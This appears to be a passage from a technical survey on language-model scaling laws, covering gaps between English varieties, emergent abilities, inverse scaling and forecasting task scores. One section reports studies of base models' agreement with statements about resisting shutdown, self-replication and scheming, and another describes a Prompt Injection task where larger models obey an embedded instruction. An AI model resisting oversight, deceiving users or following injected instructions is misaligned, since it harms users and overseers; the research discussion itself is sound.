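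Every gap narrowed, though humanities remained well behind in the models trained on DCLM Baseline. Held and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to a shortage of good legal and philosophical writing on the web. That shortage may explain the final gap, but not why humanities started furthest behind with CommonPile, which has plenty of legal and academic text.

The loss for each group of subjects fell smoothly but at different rates, which the overall average hid. A sudden jump in a single subject might not show in its group's loss.

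### Varieties of English

To compare national varieties of English, Held and colleagues used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per variety, collected to a common plan from people with at least a high-school education. They used only the written texts because the spoken American ones were unavailable. Loss fell on every variety, but the gaps with American English changed in different directions. The ranges here cover the three training corpora:

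| Variety | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Narrowed by 0 to 0.1 points |
| Nigeria | Widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

These changes are slow compared with the worked example, where the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell by more than 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. They still changed the order of the varieties. With DCLM Baseline, the models predicted Sri Lankan English better than Canadian English up to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and worse after that. Someone comparing the two only at a small budget would have picked the wrong variety as the one needing help.

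With CommonPile, Singapore reportedly overtakes Nigeria at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations and is about 3 percentage points ahead at 10²⁰. These two figures can't both be right if the slopes are as shallow as the table shows, because the lines would be only about 0.2 points apart at 10²⁰.

Across ten varieties of English, the slope was strongly correlated with the number of English speakers who were online in the variety's country when the texts were collected (r = 0.82 to 0.84). Having ten times as many speakers was associated with a slope about 0.3 to 0.4 points better. The size of the gap at small scale was not clearly related to the number of speakers. This is reasonable evidence that representation on the web affects the rate of improvement, and so whether a variety catches up. However, there are only ten data points, and the correlations for all three training corpora use the same ten sets of test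 texts. The number of people online is also only a rough guide to how much of their writing ended up in the training data.

### Larger models and longer training

Larger compute budgets allow both bigger models and more training text, so Held and colleagues tested the two separately. When they fixed the amount of text and increased model size, the gaps between varieties shifted much as they had before. Training a model of 40 million parameters on more and more text lowered loss on every variety but hardly changed the gaps with American English. They conclude that model size drives the shifts.

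The second half of that conclusion rests on one very small model. At 10 billion tokens, it would have seen 250 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the best ratio for its compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula, another tenfold increase in text would lower its loss by about 8 per cent. Going from 100 million to a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text would lower the loss by 11 per cent if that amount was 500 million tokens, or 14 per cent if it was 10 billion (Held and colleagues give both token counts). The gaps therefore had less room to change in the experiment with more text. A larger model might have learned more about Nigerian English from the extra text.

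Kaplan and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Held and colleagues found. Kaplan and colleagues reported a roughly constant gap in loss between web pages and other texts, which was about the same whether a model had reached a given loss through size or longer training. The two results seem to conflict, because if Held and colleagues are right, the gap should depend on how the model reached that loss. But the shifts Held and colleagues found were less than 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. At a loss of 2.5 nats, 1 per cent is 0.025 nats, about the same as the random variation between training runs.

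A constant gap also means different things in the two papers. If loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats on web pages and stays 0.3 nats higher on books, the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.12, which is a widening gap under a relative scaling law. The relative gap can even widen while the absolute gap shrinks. If loss on American English falls from 1.20 to 0.90 bits per byte, and loss on another variety goes from 5 to 6 per cent higher than that, the absolute gap shrinks from 0.060 to 0.054 bits per byte.

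Held and colleagues prefer ratios because a small difference in loss can make a large difference to what a capable model can do. They acknowledge that the connection between a model's loss on a variety of English and its usefulness to people who write that variety is not well studied. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) raises the more basic objection that communities may disagree about what good performance is, so a model that improves on one metric may not improve for all of them. Comparing losses by group doesn't answer that objection, because it still uses the same metric for every group.

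### A group's share of the training data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, had already proposed a formula for how a group's loss depends on its share of the training data:

loss on the group ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here m is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from all groups together, and δ is the floor on the loss. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second covers what it can learn from any group's examples.

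If σ and p in the formula are the same for every group, a developer can minimise average loss over the whole population by giving each group a share of the training data proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should supply about 19 per cent of the training data. Returns diminish within each group, so an additional example reduces a group's loss more when that group has few examples. Increasing a minority's share of the training data therefore also lowers the overall average loss, up to a point.

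Rolf and colleagues trained models on photographs, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census data. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied the proportions of two groups. Over a wide middle range of proportions, average loss barely changed, but the loss on each group varied considerably.

The formula described the general trends well, but its constants were hard to estimate. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the proportions of two genres in a new set of 40,000 reviews. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent.

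None of these experiments used language models. Held and colleagues' correlation with online populations supports the theory only loosely, though they present it as support. In the formula, changing a group's share multiplies the first term by a constant but does not change its exponent. The share affects the rate of improvement only indirectly, by changing how much of the loss comes from each term. The formula also describes the effect of adding data, but adding data barely changed the gaps in Held and colleagues' experiment.

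*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes cases where a group's share of the training data is crucial and others where it is irrelevant. Its hypothesis is that the difference depends on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representations. A developer could check this before collecting more data.

### Survey answers from under-represented countries

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used the 85 DCLM Baseline models to study how well language models reproduce people's answers and choices. The study isn't an independent test of relative scaling laws, because it did not fit them and Held worked on both papers. For the World Values Survey, it adds a loss with a known minimum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of people's answers and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two match.

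Average loss on the survey fell along a fairly straight line on log-log axes, with compute explaining 85 per cent of the variation. Compute explained 97 per cent of the variation for a collection of psychology experiments, although the slope was zero for one of them, a gambling task in which the rewards for different choices were correlated.

The evidence about under-represented populations comes mostly from a separate comparison of 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A model's general benchmark performance explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well it matched Canadian answers, but only 8 per cent for Myanmar and 6 per cent for Pakistan. This relationship was stronger for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text. Ziems and colleagues conclude that models will improve more slowly on under-represented populations.

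However, a weak correlation with benchmark scores does not imply slow improvement with compute. In the controlled set of 85 models, loss for Myanmar followed a scaling law with an r² of 0.9. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much compute would bring the divergence for Myanmar from 0.48 to about zero. Their calculation subtracts 0.25 for every tenfold increase in compute, but under the power law they say they are fitting, a slope of −0.25 would leave a divergence of about 0.16 after the same increase in compute.

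### Agreement with statements about AI risk

For their last comparison, Held and colleagues used test questions from Anthropic about attitudes such as wanting more computing power or not wanting to be shut down. They sorted 28 of these attitudes into five groups and measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer.

That probability rose with compute for self-improvement, self-replication and influence (which includes wanting power, wealth and followers). For incorrigibility, which covers resistance to shutdown and human oversight, it was flat with CommonPile and fell by 0.29 and 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute with the two web-based corpora. For scheming, which includes deceiving users and pretending to share human values, it changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 points. Held and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining at larger scale increases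 some risks by default but not others.

The changes are too small to forecast much from. All the averages stayed close to 50 per cent, where a model shows no preference between the two answers. At 0.39 points per tenfold increase, going from 50 to 40 per cent would take about 26 tenfold increases. Dividing by the figure for self-improvement makes the split look larger, because that baseline was rising. The results may also depend on the grouping. For instance, wanting power counts as influence, but wanting to acquire it discreetly counts as scheming, and wanting to become more intelligent against the wishes of the model's creators counts as self-improvement.

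These were also base models, so a higher probability for "yes" after a question about shutdown may reflect how people write about AI. It is weak evidence of what an assistant built from the model would do if someone tried to shut it down.

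## Task scores that jump or fall as models grow

Most people judge a language model by its scores on tasks, such as the percentage of arithmetic problems it gets right. Some scores stay near zero or chance over several orders of magnitude of scale and then rise sharply. Others fall as models grow. Researchers have reported both patterns in families of models whose average loss was improving smoothly, but they disagree about whether the sharp rises come from the models or from how the tasks are scored.

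### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of sharp rises in task scores and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays close to chance up to some threshold of scale, then climbs well above chance. They argued that nobody could predict such a rise by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

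Many of the reported jumps appeared in tests that used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the text without further training. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. It came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

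The threshold depends on more than the task, since LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) models did not. They suggest that PaLM had better training data or a better design, but nobody had tested each difference separately.

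A flat curve is also weak evidence that larger models will fail at a task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had proposed. Jason Wei adds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the full range of emergent abilities is unknown because nobody has tested every possible task.

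### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As a model grows, its loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly.
2. The probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly.
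3. The test gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of credit is p^L.
4. A test with too few questions records a very small chance of credit as zero.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Probability of each token being right, p | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
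| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Between 0.50 and 0.70, the model makes two fewer errors per answer, but a test of 100 questions would show almost no progress. Between 0.80 and 0.95, it makes only 1.5 fewer errors, but its score rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. When errors cluster, more answers are completely right than p^L predicts, so the jump is gentler. In their arithmetic tests, though, accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

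The assumption about smooth loss is more questionable. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with neural scaling laws, but those laws describe average loss, not loss on the tokens of one kind of answer. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 means cutting the loss on each answer token from 0.22 nats to 0.05. For a tenfold increase in parameters to do that, the loss on those tokens would need a scaling exponent of about 0.64, more than eight times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for average loss. All-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement look abrupt, but a jump this large over this range also requires the loss on answer tokens to fall much faster than average loss.

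Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual improvement, because the usual score gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. If a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. But the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

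Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, the percentage of exactly right answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, the scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance.

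For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results. More than 92 per cent of the abilities labelled emergent in a hand-compiled list appeared under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. This figure would be more informative alongside the percentage of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores. In a more direct test, LaMDA's Brier scores did not jump on tasks where its multiple-choice scores had.

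They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that compress and reconstruct small images. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

### Jumps under continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from how researchers analysed the results, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities. They acknowledge that the best score depends on what people want. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, so someone who needs the number cares about the score that requires every digit to be right, and that score produces the sharp curve.

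A smooth score isn't enough on its own to predict when the sharp one will rise. Wei and colleagues had already measured loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose task scores stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would jump. Later attempts to forecast task scores from loss have had to solve this problem.

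Some sharp improvements also remain with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses MMLU, the set of exams in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, another exam set, to test models at intermediate points in training. Accuracy, the average probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The average probability gives proportional partial credit, so a scoring cutoff can't explain its rise.

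That rise could still reflect something narrower than new knowledge of 57 subjects. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that MMLU scores jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. A model might know that Canberra is Australia's capital but fail to connect it with its answer letter. Learning to make that connection would be a real change in the model and would raise scores in every subject at once.

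Researchers have not settled whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but reports abrupt changes in continuous measures taken inside small models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the question as contested.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The training included hints marking each digit's position, and the models wrote their answers backwards, which makes carrying easier.

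At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with size, as did their average score, but the most common score across all runs jumped from low to high.

Here is an invented case in which a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
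|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A researcher who trained one model of each size would not see that the chance of success was rising steadily. They could get scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent and report an emergent ability at size 3, or get 5, 90, 5 and 90 and report that the score was erratic. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds produced a sharp jump and others produced a nearly straight line.

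They also replaced the percentage of exactly right answers with a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over all the sums. The runs still fell into two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

Some changes were abrupt, though. When Zhao and colleagues varied depth, no run succeeded on the longer sums until the networks had at least three layers. The threshold when they varied width was two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another). Some runs succeeded at those sizes, but success became the usual result only in larger networks. The size at which a single run jumps can therefore be larger than the size a model needs.

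Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a public family of models, and reset the final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored near zero, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they did not give valid answers. At 10 per cent, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. At higher proportions, every copy scored around or above chance. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently gave valid answers at 10 per cent.

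The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs. This comes close to showing directly that an average can hide a difference in ability, though the groups differed mainly in following a format, and the copies shared most of their starting parameters.

In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, the loss on individual tokens fell at about the same point each time. Results on Zhao and colleagues' tests depend more on chance, because the training data does not determine how a model should handle them. In one experiment on English questions, the training examples fitted two different grammar rules. Most six-layer networks learned the right rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the wrong one and scored zero.

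### TruthfulQA

Some scores get worse with scale. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One is about what to take for a viral infection, and a typical false answer is antibiotics. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people.

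Lin and colleagues consider this unsurprising if models learn false answers from their training text. When many writers repeat a misconception, learning it can lower a model's loss, so a model that predicts their writing better will also repeat the misconception more reliably.

The TruthfulQA questions came from a search for GPT-3's mistakes, however, and other models gave different results. Wei and colleagues report that smaller Gopher models did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 per cent above chance. TruthfulQA thus became an example of both inverse scaling, where a score gets worse as models grow, and emergence.

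### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find more tasks with falling scores. The prize pool was $250,000. Each entry needed at least 300 questions, evidence from GPT-3 models and an argument that the task mattered. Entrants could have picked questions that happened to suit GPT-3, so the organisers also tested private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They also had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98 per cent of the time. This ruled out cheating by swapping the right and wrong answers, which would also produce falling scores.

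The contest received 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes, but none won a second or grand prize, partly because many entries did not sufficiently demonstrate harm in real use. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | How it lowers the score | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | The model repeats familiar text instead of following the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection |
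| Unwanted imitation | The model reproduces mistakes that people make | Modus Tollens |
| Distractor task | The model performs an easier task that resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown |
| Misleading examples | Correct examples in the prompt share a pattern that does not hold for the question | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra |

In the Memo Trap task, the model must end a quotation with an unusual word. One prompt specifies "heavy" as the last word and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model gets credit if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". In ordinary text, "fonder" nearly always comes next, so learning to predict it makes this task harder unless the model also learns to give the instruction more weight. Scores fell steadily with scale in most model families.

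In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples, and in all of them people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. The final question breaks this pattern with David, who won a bet that had a 94 per cent chance of losing him $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning him $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he was wrong to take it, but a model that has learned "won means right" will give the opposite answer. Small models guessed, and accuracy fell below chance at about 10²² training operations, when models could pick up the misleading pattern but not the reasoning behind the answers.

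The evidence is weaker for some other winners. In Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, the correct answer was always "Yes". Models tended to score either about 100 per cent or about zero, and a general shift towards answering "No" would be enough to cause the fall in scores.

Scoring cutoffs do not explain the decline on Prompt Injection, a task scored by the loss on the correct continuation. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. Loss fell until about 10²¹ training operations, as models learned to copy the sentence, then rose as they began to follow the instruction instead.

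### Larger models that reversed the trend

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest model took more than four times as much computation as training Chinchilla. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on Repetitive Algebra, and fell throughout on the other four.

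They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can do the real task. This fits NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary questions. When asked what a beagle is not, a small model answers roughly at random. A larger one links beagles to dogs and chooses "dog", and a still larger one might take account of the "not". But they did not test this explanation experimentally.

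McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Results for GPT-4, some of which they received privately from OpenAI, were also mixed:

| Task | PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then recovered strongly | 100% |
| Modus Tollens | Fell, then partly recovered | Nearly perfect |
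| Repetitive Algebra | Improved | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Fell | Mixed |
| Memo Trap | Fell, with a slight recovery | Below chance |

The prompt also affected the trends. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example, PaLM's performance on the four remaining tasks either recovered at large scale or stayed flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was almost perfect at every size. Changing the prompt did not change the models, so their loss on ordinary text stayed the same.

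### Scores that fall during training

A model can also get worse at a task as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They used two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and the ten multiple-choice winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Scores fell clearly during training on five of the twelve tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. On all five, they fell faster in larger models. Scores may also have fallen on three more tasks, but only in the largest one or two models.

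Resisting Correction, one of these tasks, asks the model to copy a sentence that contains an error without fixing the error. Scores generally improved with both size and training, and the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until its score dropped late in training. No one would have expected the drop from testing smaller models, or the same model earlier in training. But each size was trained only once, so the drop could be peculiar to that run.

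McKenzie and colleagues had followed Anthropic models through 400 billion training tokens and found similar patterns. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the Resisting Correction task fell, rose and fell again during training. Scores on Modus Tollens also changed direction several times at every model size, perhaps because the correct answer to every question was "Yes". Extrapolating from two or three checkpoints could therefore mispredict even the direction of the next change.

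These declines resemble Xia and colleagues' finding that the loss on some tokens rises while the average falls. But a task score can decline even if the loss improves on every token of ordinary text. Scores on Memo Trap, for example, can decline just because models become more likely to finish familiar quotations.

### Later models and the choice of tasks

The most recent model in these studies of inverse scaling is GPT-4, from 2023, so they do not establish which trends persist in models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-4's results suggest that inverse scaling on Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens is unlikely to persist in much stronger models. McKenzie and colleagues expected Prompt Injection to be more persistent, because the models they studied had no built-in way to separate a developer's instructions from other text. They thought marking the different parts of the input could help.

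A good score from a new assistant would show that it no longer fails the task, but not that scores have stopped falling as models grow. Testing that would require base models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Post-training can also change the result in either direction. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on Resisting Correction declined more steeply with size in some models trained to follow instructions.

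None of these studies shows how common falling scores are. Eleven of the 99 entries won, but this doesn't mean that scores fall on 11 per cent of tasks, because every entrant was looking for a task where they would. Michaelov and Bergen's five out of twelve is no better as an estimate, because they chose only tasks on which earlier researchers had seen scores fall with model size.

Counts of emergent abilities have a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 possible curves, although they give the total as about a million. Either way, some curves would probably jump by chance. To estimate fairly how often scores jump or fall, researchers would need tasks chosen without regard to their trends and several training runs at each model size.

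## Attempts to predict task scores from loss

Developers can often forecast a large model's average loss to within 1 or 2 per cent, but they also want to know how well the model will answer questions and solve problems. Task scores and loss are closely related among models trained on the same text. But forecasting the score on a particular task is much less reliable than forecasting loss, because the score also depends on things that average loss does not measure.

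### Scores and loss across model sizes

Xia and colleagues found that OPT models of different sizes got similar average scores on 74 tasks when their perplexity was equal. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss for one task at a time. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 question sets. For each set, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

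On eight of the 12 tasks, scores improved steadily from the start, and their correlation with loss was between −0.96 and −0.99. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

The shared threshold is surprising because the four tests are so different. Learning the multiple-choice format can't fully explain it, because GSM8K doesn't use that format, and scores on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are simply harder.

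A threshold like this is hard to forecast. All the models with a loss above 2.2 had about the same MMLU score, so their scores did not indicate where the improvement would begin. Even a small error in the threshold would cause a large error in the predicted scale. For example, if the irreducible loss is 1.70 and each tenfold increase in scale leaves 80 per cent of the reducible loss, a forecast that put the threshold at 2.25 instead of 2.20 would underestimate the required scale by a factor of 2.7.

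Du and colleagues also read losses and scores from the published plots for LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. For each task, most points again fell on one curve. Early in training, though, the largest model scored worse than smaller ones with the same loss. They suspect that Meta had smoothed the plots, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

### The effect of the training data

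Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined what else could change the relationship. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared models that differed in training data, tokenizer, architecture, size, context length or optimizer settings. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text, L_x, and the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, L_y. The two losses generally followed a shifted power law:

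L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses for models trained on a given dataset, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The other changes had little or no effect, even when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced a Transformer with Mamba, a network design that carries forward a running summary of the text.

These are the losses for six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens:

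| Training data | Design | General text | Correct answers, five tests | Correct answers, MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

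The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text, but the C4 model's loss on MMLU answers was more than twice as high. The Pile models had the lowest loss on general text, so a developer using that measure to choose a training set would have picked the Pile, even though its models did much worse on the MMLU answers than the FineWeb-Edu models.

Models trained on the same data were much more alike, but did not match exactly. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on the answers was 0.16 lower than Llama's, even though its general loss was slightly higher. Some public models also did not fit the curves, perhaps because they used the same weights to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

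The main limitation is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the power law while its accuracy never rose above chance. Their results show that loss on general text predicts loss on answers when the training data stay the same, but predicting how many questions a model gets right also requires relating loss on answers to accuracy.

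### An average over 17 tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, took that step for an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Within each collection, the average error rate on 17 tasks followed

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on general text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss, the last term is small and the error is close to ε. As loss falls, each further reduction lowers the error by more than the last. They combined this formula with a scaling law for loss and predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point. The model took 20 times as much computation as the runs used for the forecast.

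The choice of tasks made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This removed tasks on which small models scored near chance, where a later jump would be hardest to foresee.

Averaging also made the prediction easier. If forecasts for 17 tasks were each off by about 4 points, and the errors were unrelated, their average would typically be off by only about 1 point. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate even when the forecasts for individual tasks are fairly poor. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks are harder to predict.

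### From computation to task loss to accuracy

To predict scores on individual tasks, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a two-step method:

1. Predict the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to that task's questions, from the number of parameters and training tokens. They used the Chinchilla formula, fitted separately for each task.
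2. Convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is near chance when the task loss is high and approaches 100 per cent as it nears zero.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to a "ladder" of 16 small models. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text per size. The second step also used about 1,400 checkpoints from those runs. The ladder took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

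An invented case shows how an error in the task loss affects the predicted score. On a test with four options per question, let

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(8(L − 0.8)))

where L is the task loss in bits per byte. A loss of 0.80 gives an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. If the true loss is 5 per cent lower, at 0.76, the accuracy is 68.5 per cent, so the forecast is 6 points too low. At a loss of 1.20, where the curve is flatter, the same percentage error changes the score by less than 2 points.

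Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the two target models were as follows, in percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Task | 7 billion, predicted | 7 billion, actual | 13 billion, predicted | 13 billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
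| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The MMLU forecasts were within a point, but both models did about 10 points better than predicted on ARC-Challenge. That test has 1,172 questions, so its sampling error is about 1.4 points, and the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Much of the error came from the first step, which overestimated task loss for both ARC tests. When Bhagia and colleagues used the target models' real task losses in the second step, the average error across all the tasks fell from about 6 per cent of the score to around 4 per cent.

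They had also left out two tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the losses and scores were too noisy. Among the remaining tasks, forecasts were worse for those whose scores varied more between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer can measure that variation in a small model to get some warning of which forecasts may be unreliable.

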